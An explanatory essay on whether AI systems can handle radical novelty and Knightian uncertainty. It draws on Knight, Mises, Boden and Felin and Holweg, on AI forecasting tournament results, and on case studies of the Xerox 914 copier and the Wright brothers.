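# Can AI systems make open-ended discoveries under radical novelty?

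## What do radical novelty and judgment mean here?

In economics and decision theory, a situation or result is radically novel when it was missing from the state space, the list of outcomes that a decision maker considered possible. Judgment means making and acting on a decision when no rule or calculation determines what to do. Writers on entrepreneurship have long used both ideas to explain what the founders of firms do. Since the arrival of large language models, some of these writers have also used them to argue that there is a limit to what AI can do.

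They argue that machine learning extrapolates frequencies by carrying the pattern of many past examples forward. Scientific discovery and enterprise deal with things that have never happened before and therefore have no frequency, so they conclude that a machine cannot originate either one. Felin and Holweg (2024) describe AI as "largely backward-looking and imitative" and human thought as forward-looking and capable of real novelty. Van den Hauwe (2023), in *Why Machines Will Not Replace Entrepreneurs*, goes further, claiming that the networks behind modern AI are "nothing but a general form of regression models", that is, curves fitted to data, and that no machine will ever do an entrepreneur's work.

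### Risk, uncertainty and the missing outcome

This claim rests on a distinction from Knight (1921), *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, which sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. People can calculate the probability of each roll of a fair die, but they estimate the probability of a building fire by counting past fires. Knight's other example of counting, taken from the economist von Mangoldt, is bursting champagne bottles. Suppose that each bottle in a cellar has a 2 percent chance of bursting, independently of the rest. The producer can't know whether a particular bottle will burst, but about 200 of 10,000 will, with a typical deviation of only 14 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98). The producer can therefore treat the loss as a fixed cost, like labor or materials.

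For a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, Knight wrote, there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances", so the manufacturer has only an estimate. Knight reserved the word "risk" for the dice and bottles and called the manufacturer's situation "uncertainty", which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

Haloid, a small company in Rochester, New York, that later became Xerox, faced radical novelty in the late 1950s with its 914 copier. Pings, in *February 28 Marks a Date of Distinction in Xerox History*, describes the 914 as the first fully automatic copier to use plain paper. Visintin reports that each machine would cost an estimated $2,000 to make, when competing copiers sold for about $300, and that Eastman Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined a partnership. Mehta (2010), in *The office copier turns 50!*, recounts that IBM had hired the consultants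 Arthur D. Little, who saw "no future in the office copying market" for the machine. According to EBSCO, IBM believed that the market would not exceed 5,000 copiers. Xerox sold more than 200,000 of them, and Haloid's revenue rose from $32 million in 1959 to over $500 million in 1966. Nobody could have calculated those figures from past sales, because there had been no earlier automatic plain-paper copiers.

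Knight did not think the line was sharp. Nothing is absolutely unique, so anyone who accepts a loose enough similarity can form a class, such as factory extensions or launches of expensive office machines. One can also group one person's past decisions across all sorts of situations. Knight doubted that a manufacturer would rely on the success rate of other people's factories, but he thought businesses constantly rely on a person's record when deciding whom to put in charge. Whether a case "has no frequency" therefore depends partly on who picks the class.

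An outcome can be uncertain in Knight's sense even when someone has thought of it. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, use roulette to distinguish outcomes a person has thought of from those they haven't. A European wheel has pockets numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel adds a 00. A gambler who knows both wheels but wrongly believes the one in the room is European has thought of 00 and ruled it out, whereas one who has never heard of the American wheel hasn't thought of it. Both will lose if the ball lands on 00, but new evidence about the wheel could lead the first gambler to raise its probability, while the second can't give it a probability until somebody mentions it.

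By that test, the sale of 200,000 copiers was probably not radically novel, because someone who forecasts a ceiling of 5,000 can still imagine a larger number. A better candidate is the behavior behind the sales, in which office workers copied papers that nobody would have bothered to copy before. Mehta attributes the consultants' mistake largely to their talking to mailroom managers, who knew the paperwork that offices already had.

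Many economists reject Knight's distinction. According to Bhidé's *Uncertainty and Enterprise* (2025), mainstream microeconomics since Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Milton Friedman has assumed that a rational person can always assign a personal probability to an outcome. Someone whose probabilities are inconsistent would accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. Bhidé replies that people seldom reason this way, and that "a 90% probability" is usually a figure of speech for confidence.

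Even if the mainstream economists are right, their argument covers only outcomes that someone has listed. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus. The conservationist assigns a probability of 0.9 to the moth eating the cactus and 0.1 to its failing to. The moth might also become a pest and eat native plants, but the calculation gives that outcome no weight. Because the two probabilities already add up to one, nothing in the calculation shows that an outcome is missing. Steele and Stefánsson think people can reasonably expect surprises, because they learn in which situations their lists tend to be incomplete, but they cannot say in advance what the surprise will be.

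Scholars disagree about whether Knight himself had missing outcomes in mind. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), who also draw on his unpublished papers, believe he did. In *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, they read him as saying that the set of possibilities is unknowable under true uncertainty. Bhidé reads Knight as concerned with routine one-off questions, and deliberately leaves out "unknown unknowns". The text of Knight's book favors Bhidé's reading. The manufacturer knows well enough what may happen, since the new capacity will either pay or not. Knight lists separately, "for completeness", occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. Knightian uncertainty is therefore different from radical novelty, and a machine might be able to handle only one of them.

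For Knight, people use judgment when they can neither calculate a probability nor work it out by counting past cases. They form an estimate and then estimate how far to trust it, and their action depends as much on that trust as on the estimate itself. Bhidé briefly defines judgment as an "actionable opinion". Haloid's managers needed such an opinion to go ahead after three much larger companies had said no.

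### How a language model is trained, and where "only statistics" fits

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers first train it to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a passage of text. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually follows, its penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. An automatic procedure then shifts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

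At this stage "only statistics" accurately describes the aim, because the model scores well by matching the training distribution, the statistical pattern its examples come from. But the phrase is misleading if it suggests that the model looks up counts in a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible passages of ten tokens, far more than people have ever written, so most possible passages of that length or longer have no frequency to look up. The model has to compute a probability from whatever regularities its parameters encode. The aim of training does not settle whether those regularities are shallow associations between words or something closer to a theory of the subject.

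The Mises Institute's *No Country for Old Probability Theorists* concludes that language models operate under risk, not Knightian uncertainty, because they predict the next word. It acknowledges that others dispute whether such systems can generate novelty. Next-word prediction alone doesn't show that models are confined to risk, because their probabilities attach to tokens, not to events in the world. A 3 percent probability for the word "lease" in a sentence about copiers, for example, is not an estimate of whether leasing copiers will be profitable. A model's tokens are also a fixed set, but like the letters of an alphabet, they can be combined to express any idea a person can put into words, including one nobody has had yet. That doesn't mean a model will ever produce such an idea, or that anything in the system will identify it as worth keeping.

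After next-word prediction comes reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, and a verifier, meaning a procedure that checks a proposed answer, marks each attempt right or wrong. The verifier may compare the attempt with a stored solution, run a set of tests on a computer program, or check a proof line by line. The training procedure then raises the probability of the steps that led to right answers. If 3 attempts out of 100 pass, lines of reasoning like those three become more common next time. (Developers use a similar procedure with human ratings in place of the verifier, mostly to make models helpful and safe.)

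The procedure at this stage is still statistical, because it works by sampling and averaging, but it gives no reward for resembling past text. An argument that hardly any human author would have written gets the full reward if it passes the verifier's check. The procedure is still limited, because it cannot reward an attempt that never appears in the sample, and people usually choose both the problems and the verifier.

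Developers also connect the finished model to other software. The model can then search the web, write and run a program, or propose thousands of candidate solutions, and a verifier keeps the few that pass. The parameters usually stay fixed, but the model receives information that was in no training text, such as the output of a program it has just run. "Only statistics" describes one component of such a system, but not a proof checker, which applies rules of logic. Klein (2026), in *The Economics of AI*, describes today's models as predicting the next word, which is right about how they produce text but leaves out the checked answers and the tools.

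None of this would have made Haloid's decision easy. A system with tools could have arranged a survey of office workers instead of mailroom managers, if anything had prompted it to. But no proof checker could have verified that offices would want a 914, and the only decisive test was to build the machine and offer it to them.

### Four levels of novelty

The word "new" is ambiguous, and the claim about machines changes with its meaning. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas. An idea may be new only to the person who has it, or new in history as well. Boden describes three ways new ideas come about: exploration, combination and transformation. These three, with one addition, give four levels of novelty.

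The lowest level of novelty is a new case of a known kind. Boden's exploratory creativity typically produces novelty at this level, because it involves working within the rules of an accepted theory or style to find out what they permit. A chemist explores in this sense when she accepts that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms and works out one more string. For the copier firm, a new case is the next law office that asks for a machine after a hundred others have taken one.

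A new combination joins familiar ideas that had little to do with each other. Boden calls this combinational creativity and gives the example of William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump. Haloid combined two existing ideas, copying and leasing, when it dealt with the price of the 914 by leasing the machine for $95 a month with service and support, as Visintin describes. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, trace the rise of Xerox to an effective business model, so the combination mattered.

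A new concept lets people think things that their earlier ideas did not allow. Boden calls this transformational creativity, and her example is benzene. Chemists could not conceive of benzene as a ring while they assumed that every organic molecule was an open string. Friedrich von Kekulé changed that assumption and opened up a new branch of chemistry. Steele and Stefánsson also distinguish novel concepts, such as the electron, from novel combinations of concepts, such as the global greenhouse effect. Xerography, the process used in the 914, is harder to classify. It made images with opposing electric charges on a coated drum, which one could call either a new concept or a clever combination of known physical effects.

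Boden's scheme has no level for new questions or goals. Decision theory usually leaves them out too: Steele and Stefánsson explicitly take an agent's ends as given. Some economists of the Austrian school treat them as central. Van den Hauwe quotes Jesús Huerta de Soto, who says human beings most resemble their creator when they discover "new ends and means". IBM's consultants asked whether the 914 could win a place in the office copying market. A new question would have been what offices might start doing with paper once copying took no effort.

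The boundaries between these levels are not sharp. Boden concedes that any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether a change is a tweak or a transformation. The levels also don't run from easy to hard for a computer, since Boden thought combination was the hardest of her three for machines. A program can join stored ideas "until kingdom come", she wrote, but the programs of 2009, which predated large language models, lacked the broad knowledge needed to pick out the apt combinations.

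The economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), defined enterprise as the carrying out of new combinations, and listed five sorts: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply and a new organization of an industry. The 914 belongs on that list. By this definition, a machine is not excluded from entrepreneurs' work just because its output is recombination, as critics commonly say. But Schumpeter stressed the carrying out. His entrepreneur need not have invented anything but must get the thing done, which a machine that only proposes combinations does not do. He later came to think that this work could become routine even when people did it. Burgin (2014), in *Toward an Intellectual History of Uncertainty*, quotes his remark from the 1940s that "innovation itself is being reduced to routine" by teams of trained specialists.

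### What "AI cannot do this" may stand for

*Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) sets out to make the denial of machine judgment falsifiable. That requires knowing which denial is at issue, and there are at least seven:

- A machine cannot judge well in a one-off case, where there is no class of similar cases to count. (Ludwig von Mises called this case probability, as opposed to class probability.)
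- A machine cannot produce a result that was missing from the state space. This splits again, by whether the result is a combination or a concept, and by whether it is new to the machine or new in history.
- A machine can produce novelties in quantity but cannot tell the valuable ones from the rest unless someone supplies a verifier.
- A machine cannot set its own questions and goals, or cannot go on doing so indefinitely, which researchers call open-endedness.
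- A machine cannot hold final authority. The Mises Institute post allows it only "derived" judgment, on behalf of an owner who can always take the decision back, and Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* adds that it cannot assume responsibility for the outcome. This denial concerns property and accountability at least as much as ability.
- A machine cannot "really" create or judge, however good its output. Boden separates this philosophical claim from the factual claim that computers could never even appear creative. Performance can refute the factual claim but not the philosophical one.
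- No machine ever could do these things, as opposed to the machines of a given year. Van den Hauwe asserts the permanent version, on the ground that nobody can adequately model the human mind and its surroundings in mathematics.

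## Can a system that learns from many cases judge an event that happens once?

The claim that a machine cannot judge a one-off event rests on a distinction that the Austrian-school economist Ludwig von Mises drew in *Human Action* (1949). Mises Daily reprints the chapter as *Uncertainty*. Mises was objecting to economists and mathematicians who attached probabilities to human affairs, not writing about machines.

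### Class probability and case probability

In class probability, we know how a class of events behaves, but all we know about any single event is that it belongs to the class. Mises's example is a lottery with ninety tickets, five of which will win. The ratio of one in eighteen describes the ninety tickets together, and a buyer learns nothing from it about their own ticket.

Insurance works because the insurer covers the whole class. Suppose ten men put their names in a box, and the man whose name is drawn must pay $100. An insurer who covers all ten for $10 each collects $100 and pays out $100, whoever loses. An insurer who covers only one man for $10 will either gain $10 or lose $90. Mises calls the second insurer a gambler, although both use the same probability of one in ten.

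In case probability, we know some of the factors that will decide a particular event but not the others. Mises's example is the American presidential election of 1944. A constitutional lawyer may find it useful to group presidential elections together, but Mises wrote that for someone wondering whether Franklin Roosevelt will win, this election is "a class by itself". He thought people deal with such cases through what he called understanding, a grasp of the motives, aims and means of those involved.

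Mises held that no number can express case probability. A man who puts Roosevelt's chances at 9 to 1 can't mean that Roosevelt would win nine out of ten elections of the same type, because there are no others of the same type. Mises called the figure a metaphor that likens Roosevelt's position to holding 90 percent of the tickets in a lottery. He also didn't think a bet would reveal a true probability, because the odds a man offers reflect his taste for betting as well as his opinion.

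If Mises was right, a model that only extrapolates from past frequencies has no basis for forecasting an election or a product launch. But he ruled out numerical probabilities for such events no matter who assigns them, so his argument applies to a human forecaster's odds of 9 to 1 as much as to a machine's. People keep an advantage only if machines cannot do what he called understanding, and he gives no argument in his chapter that they can't.

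One of his supporting arguments is also weak. He imagines that one football team, the Blues, has won every past game against another, the Yellows. If this were knowledge about a class, he says, we would be certain that the Blues will win tomorrow, and since we are not certain, it must not be knowledge about a class. But an unbroken record doesn't justify certainty even within a class. By Laplace's rule of succession, a team that has won all *n* of its games has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of winning the next, if the games are alike and every win rate was equally likely at the outset. After ten wins that is 11/12, or about 92 percent, so class reasoning can produce the kind of confident but uncertain forecast that Mises thought it could not.

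His more serious claim is that human affairs contain no constant relations of the kind found in nature, because people's wants and knowledge change. A past frequency may therefore stop holding without warning. How often that happens is a factual question that forecasting records can help answer.

### Who chooses the class?

Mises also describes a doctor who knows that 70 percent of people with a certain disease recover, and who therefore gives an unknown patient chances of 7 to 3. After learning that the patient is young and vigorous, the doctor raises the chances to 9 to 1. Mises says the doctor is still reporting a class frequency, but for a narrower class. But the doctor cannot determine from either frequency which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, which arises because every individual belongs to many classes with different frequencies.

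An insurer faces the same problem when it prices fire insurance for a house. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 200 wooden houses burns down each year, but only 1 in 1,000 houses with new wiring. For a $300,000 wooden house with new wiring, the expected yearly loss is $1,500 using the rate for wooden houses and $300 using the rate for newly wired ones. The insurer could count only houses that are wooden, newly wired, near a fire station, and owned by non-smokers, but that might leave perhaps forty houses. Even if their true rate is 1 in 200, there is an 82 percent chance that none of the forty will burn down in a given year, in which case a naive insurer would conclude that the risk is zero.

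Any house is unique if we describe it in enough detail, and we can describe the 1944 election generally enough to group it with other elections in which a sitting president ran again. Houses and elections therefore differ in degree, by how many similar cases there are and how steady their frequency is.

A model can choose among classes when people have recorded the relevant features. Given twenty facts about each of a million houses, a training procedure tries different weightings of those facts and keeps the ones that best predict fires in houses it has not seen, without anyone having to name the classes. The model can also estimate the risk for a rare kind of house from data on houses that resemble it in some respects. However, the model is limited to the facts people chose to record. If scooter batteries charging in hallways begin to cause fires, and people did not record anything about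 scooters, reweighting the facts will not reveal the cause.

A language model is less confined, because it can read any description of a house and bring up batteries itself. Whether it brings up the right things has to be tested. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, is optimistic. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he argues that people often use judgment because analysis would take too long, and that an AI can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical frequencies. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. But he also says that such systems sometimes miss connections other forecasters would make, and choosing a reference class depends on seeing connections.

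### Giving a single event a number

Bayesians reject Mises's premise that a probability must describe a class. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti soon afterwards, treated probability as a degree of belief, which a person reveals through bets. Someone who believes to degree 0.9 that Roosevelt will win regards 90 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if he does. The bet concerns only this election, so no class of elections is needed. But a person whose beliefs are inconsistent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who would pay 90 cents for the Roosevelt ticket and 20 cents for one on his opponent, Thomas Dewey, would spend $1.10 on two tickets that can return at most $1.

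Some writers close to Mises's tradition have taken the Bayesian side. *Single Trial Probability Applications* describes Crovelli's disagreement with Richard von Mises, a mathematician and Ludwig's brother. On Richard's theory, nobody can give a probability for a single boxing match, even with a record of similar matches. Crovelli answers that probability should mean a measure of our uncertainty, so a single match can have one.

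Consistency alone is a weak requirement, because a person who gave Dewey 90 percent and Roosevelt 10 would also pass. To judge how good someone's beliefs are, we need to compare them with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, we write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the forecast probability, square the difference, and average over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

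Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to each of ten unrelated events, such as an election result, a merger and a court ruling, and eight of them happen. Each of the eight has a squared error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and each of the other two has a squared error of (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. The total is 0.32 + 1.28 = 1.60, so the mean score is 0.16. Someone who always answered 0.5 would score 0.25 whatever happened. If only five of the ten events had happened, the first forecaster would have scored 0.34, which is worse than always answering 0.5.

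The score also deals with Mises's complaint about the taste for betting. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.8 but reports *q*, the expected score is 0.8(1 − *q*)² + 0.2*q*², which is lowest when *q* is 0.8. A forecaster who exaggerates to 0.95 can expect 0.1825 instead of 0.16. (Exaggeration can still pay in a contest that rewards only the winner.)

The ten events have only the forecaster in common, so the class consists of forecasts, not elections or mergers. How often those forecasts come true can be useful for the next one. Platt scaling, for example, uses settled questions to correct probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that it improved AI forecasters' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The gain is small, but forecasts could not be systematically too high or too low if "9 to 1" were merely a metaphor.

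A score measures a forecaster's accuracy over many questions and cannot show that any one forecast was right. If Roosevelt had lost, that alone would not have refuted a forecast that gave him a 0.9 chance of winning. Ten questions are also too few to judge a forecaster. Someone who gave heads a probability of 0.8 on each of ten flips of a fair coin would see at least eight heads about 5.5 percent of the time.

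A good average is also less useful to someone who faces a single large decision. Knight wrote that being able to measure uncertainty makes no practical difference to someone who deals with a situation entirely on its own (available at Econlib). Haloid staked its future on one product, the 914 copier, so it was in the position of Mises's insurer with a single customer. An investor with shares in fifty such companies would have been closer to the insurer who covers all ten men.

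### How AI forecasters score

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that each season has about fifty questions and gives as an example "Who will win the upcoming Nepali elections?", which is the kind of event Mises had in mind. People took the first two places in the spring of 2026, and Preseen's AI came third. In September an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). With only about fifty questions, luck can strongly affect the ranking. In August, when AI systems held five of the top ten places, de Neufville compared such results to exhibition matches.

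Metaculus makes a more careful comparison in a separate series, FutureEval. It reports that 173 AI forecasting programs, or bots, competed on 297 questions in the spring 2026 tournament. Outside developers ran 111 of the bots and Metaculus ran the rest. Ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. The organizers formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so that a bot could not join the team through luck on the shared questions. Each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts on yes-or-no questions and an average of their probability distributions on numerical questions.

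The results are measured in points on a logarithmic scale, not as Brier scores. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the Pros gave it. If the Pros gave 80 percent to an event that happened, a gap of 20 points means the bots gave it about 65.5 percent, and a gap of 0.26 points means they gave it 79.8 percent.

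| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significant (p = 0.935) |

Metaculus saw no clear trend in the gap between the Pro and bot teams through the first four seasons, the last of which compared them on 93 questions. Metaculus (2026) planned 300 to 500 questions for each season's bot tournament, and 274 bots took part in summer 2026. By then the gap had almost closed. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten Pros beat the ten-bot team by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about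 93 percent of the time. The teams may still differ, but by too little for the tournament to detect.

The near-tie was between the Pros and a selected team of bots. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the Pros. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), gives similar but weaker evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Some questions also come with a market price, which a program can copy. *The Copier Line* finds that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

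Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has not found that language models match superforecasters in its client work, though it calls the sample small. It also says Metaculus's Pros lead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in 2026.

On this evidence, the lack of an obvious class does not prevent a machine from forecasting a single event about as well as skilled people do. But the tournaments test this imperfectly, because their questions vary in how much precedent they have. Metaculus gives as typical examples how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file for its first public share offering before March 15. Tesla reports deliveries every quarter, while a company files for its first offering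 only once. The spring analysis separates results by answer format rather than by precedent, so it can't show whether the bots did worse on the unusual questions.

### What the questions supply

In these tournaments, forecasters receive the set of possible outcomes along with the question. Metaculus's own bots get the question, its background, the exact criteria for settling it and a summary of the news. Metaculus instructs them to describe one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes" before giving a probability. It also advises them to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

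The answers to a yes-or-no question cover every outcome, including those nobody has imagined. If an unforeseen scandal had stopped OpenAI from filing, the answer would have been no, and a bot that gave filing a low probability would have scored well without having thought of the scandal. Good scores on such questions therefore don't show that a forecaster can think of possibilities that others have missed.

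In 1959 someone could have asked whether Haloid would place more than 5,000 of its copiers by 1966. A good forecaster, human or machine, could have answered with a probability and been scored on it. Someone could also have asked whether office workers would start copying papers they had never bothered to copy, but thinking of that question would already have been most of the discovery.

Haloid's managers also needed to know what would happen *if* they leased the machine instead of selling it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on them. Conditional forecasts are difficult to score because no one observes the outcome of the option not taken.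 The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on. Even if a conditional forecast were reliable, someone would still have to decide whether to act on it, and whether a machine may make that decision is a separate question from whether it can forecast.

Forecasts of AI progress show how a changing process can mislead both people and machines. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters said in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems that carried million-dollar prizes. AI solved one, so a forecast of 0.05 received a Brier penalty of 0.9025, close to the maximum of 1. A single miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since events given a 5 percent chance should happen one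 time in twenty. But Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in the same direction suggest that they have relied on past rates that no longer hold. Mises warned about this kind of instability, although in this case the forecasters had already identified the outcome as a possibility.

Programs can now write forecasting questions as well as answer them. Metaculus has automated both writing and settling the questions in MiniBench, a smaller contest of about sixty questions every two weeks. But people set the format, which requires an answer that the system can check soon afterwards. A question such as "What might offices do with paper once copying takes no effort?" does not fit that format, because nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

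## Can a system trained on the past form a theory that the past contradicts?

AI forecasters rely heavily on how often similar things have happened before. In 1902, this would have led them to consider powered, heavier-than-air flight unlikely any time soon, because everyone who had tried it had failed and some had died. Felin and Holweg use this example in *Theory Is All You Need* to argue that AI cannot originate new knowledge. On their account, inventors and founders sometimes believe something despite existing evidence against it, and this leads them to run experiments that produce new data. A system that matches its beliefs to past data would have no reason to run those experiments.

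### Beliefs that run ahead of the data

Felin and Holweg start by comparing how much data people and machines need. They estimate that an early 2024 language model was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. A child hears roughly 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years. If a token counts as a word, the model receives about 350,000 times as many words as the child. Children still produce sentences unlike any they have heard, so Felin and Holweg conclude that people bring something of their own to the data. They call this a theory, loosely meaning a guess about how things work that guides what a person notices and tries. The comparison shows that children learn from far less data, but a system that needs more may still be able to go beyond its training data.

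On the usual view of rationality, a belief should be as strong as the evidence for it, and Bayes' rule is used to calculate that strength. Suppose an engineer thinks a new engine has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and it then passes a test that 90 percent of sound engines and 30 percent of faulty ones pass. The engineer should now put the chance at 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 percent. Felin and Holweg call this match between belief and evidence data-belief symmetry, and they think AI systems are built on it.

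A data-belief asymmetry occurs when someone believes something more strongly than the current data warrant. Felin and Holweg think this can be useful, although psychologists usually treat it as a fault and call it confirmation bias or wishful thinking. A person who already believes something is possible asks what would have to be true for it to work, designs an experiment to find out, and so obtains data that nobody had before. People can use Bayes' rule to revise a belief once the data arrive, but not to decide which data to look for.

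### The evidence against flight

In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than about 50 pounds. Ostriches and emus cannot fly, and turkeys and bustards can barely take off. LeConte concluded that human flight was impossible. The astronomer Simon Newcomb added in 1901 that fliers range in size from insects to the condor, which struggles to take off after a heavy meal. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died in a flying accident in 1896. When Samuel Langley's machine failed before a crowd in 1903, the *New York Times* estimated that flight was one to ten million years away, but the Wright brothers flew that December.

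LeConte had found a real pattern, but it reflects the limits of muscle. If a bird doubles in every dimension, its weight rises eightfold and its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger bird must fly about 1.4 times as fast. It then needs about 11 times the power (8 × 1.4) but has only eight times the muscle. An engine that delivers more power per pound than muscle escapes this limit. The same birds could therefore count against human flight or leave it open, depending on the theory used to interpret them. Felin and Holweg quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "things are not labeled evidence in nature."

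Wilbur Wright knew how his view looked to others, and wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". (He wrote this to the engineer Octave Chanute in 1900, not to Langley in 1899 as Felin and Holweg say.) He and his brother Orville asked the Smithsonian Institution for the records of earlier attempts and studied why each had failed. They divided flight into three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had looked at the weight of birds, but the Wrights watched how birds set their wings in a turn. From this they developed wing warping, in which the pilot twists the wings to roll the aircraft.

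Engineers of the time calculated lift with the formula *L* = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*, where *S* is the wing's area in square feet, *V* is the air speed in miles per hour, *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *k* is a constant for the pressure of moving air. The accepted value of *k* was 0.005, but the Wrights' own figure was about 0.0033. For a 300-square-foot wing in a 20-mile-an-hour wind, with *C* at 0.5, the formula gives 300 pounds of lift with the old constant, enough to raise a glider and pilot that together weigh 240 pounds. With the corrected constant, it gives 198 pounds, which is too little to lift them.

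The Wrights also built a wind tunnel, where they could test many small wings cheaply without risking their lives. They varied shape and angle one at a time and recorded each wing's lift and drag. Lilienthal's tables, which covered a single wing shape, had overstated lift in places.

### Did the Wrights believe against the evidence?

Felin and Holweg's claim that "no rational Bayesian should have believed in heavier-than-air flight" is too strong, because it assumes that the right evidence was the record of complete attempts. If a hundred people had tried and failed, Laplace's rule of succession would have given the next one a chance of about 1 percent. But a Bayesian who asked separately about lift, power and steering would have found a more mixed record. Lilienthal had glided successfully many times before his fatal crash, and engines were getting lighter. Steering was the least settled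 of the three, and the Wrights worked on it from the start. They kept their goal through many failures, but changed their numbers whenever these didn't match a measurement.

An experimenter also doesn't have to believe an idea to test it. Suppose a laboratory has twenty unrelated ideas and gives each a 5 percent chance of working. It expects each one to fail, but the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If each test costs $1,000, a test is worth running whenever success would bring in more than $20,000. Felin and Holweg obscure this possibility by measuring the strength of a belief by a person's willingness to act on it, even though people buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down.

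A stubborn belief may still be useful because it keeps someone working for years on a project that others would drop. But inventors of perpetual-motion machines have been as stubborn as the Wrights. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case that turned out well, and that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a belief is delusional or ahead of its time. They fault language models for being unable to tell the difference, but by their own account people have trouble with this too.

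### Text, causes and experiments

Their case against machines combines three claims: a model's beliefs follow its training text, it cannot reason about causes, and it cannot intervene in the world. Each claim applies differently to an AI agent that designs and runs experiments.

To show that a model's output reflects its training text, Felin and Holweg imagine a model trained in 1633 on everything people had written by then. Most of those texts placed the Earth at the center of the universe, so the model would describe Galileo's view as delusional. It would be more likely to endorse astrology, on which the astronomer Tycho Brahe had written at length. Felin and Holweg argue that truth, for such a model, is a by-product of how often people have repeated a claim.

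Next-word training pushes a model's default answers toward common opinion, but to predict the pages of Copernicus as well as those of Ptolemy, the model has to encode something of both theories. A user can then ask what each one implies. If Venus circles the Sun, it should at times look almost full. In Ptolemy's system, Venus stays between the Earth and the Sun and should never look more than a crescent. Galileo had seen a nearly full Venus through his telescope in 1610. A system that compared the two predictions with his observations would have had grounds to reject Ptolemy's theory, however many books supported it. It could not yet have ruled out Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. Most educated people in 1633 also sided with the old books, so the thought experiment compares a machine's typical answer with the view of one exceptional man.

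The claim is also somewhat dated. *Strategy Science* accepted the paper on September 4, 2024, according to Felin and Holweg's publication record, eight days before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained at length by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. When a verifier checks the answers, this training rewards a correct one no matter how rarely people have given it.

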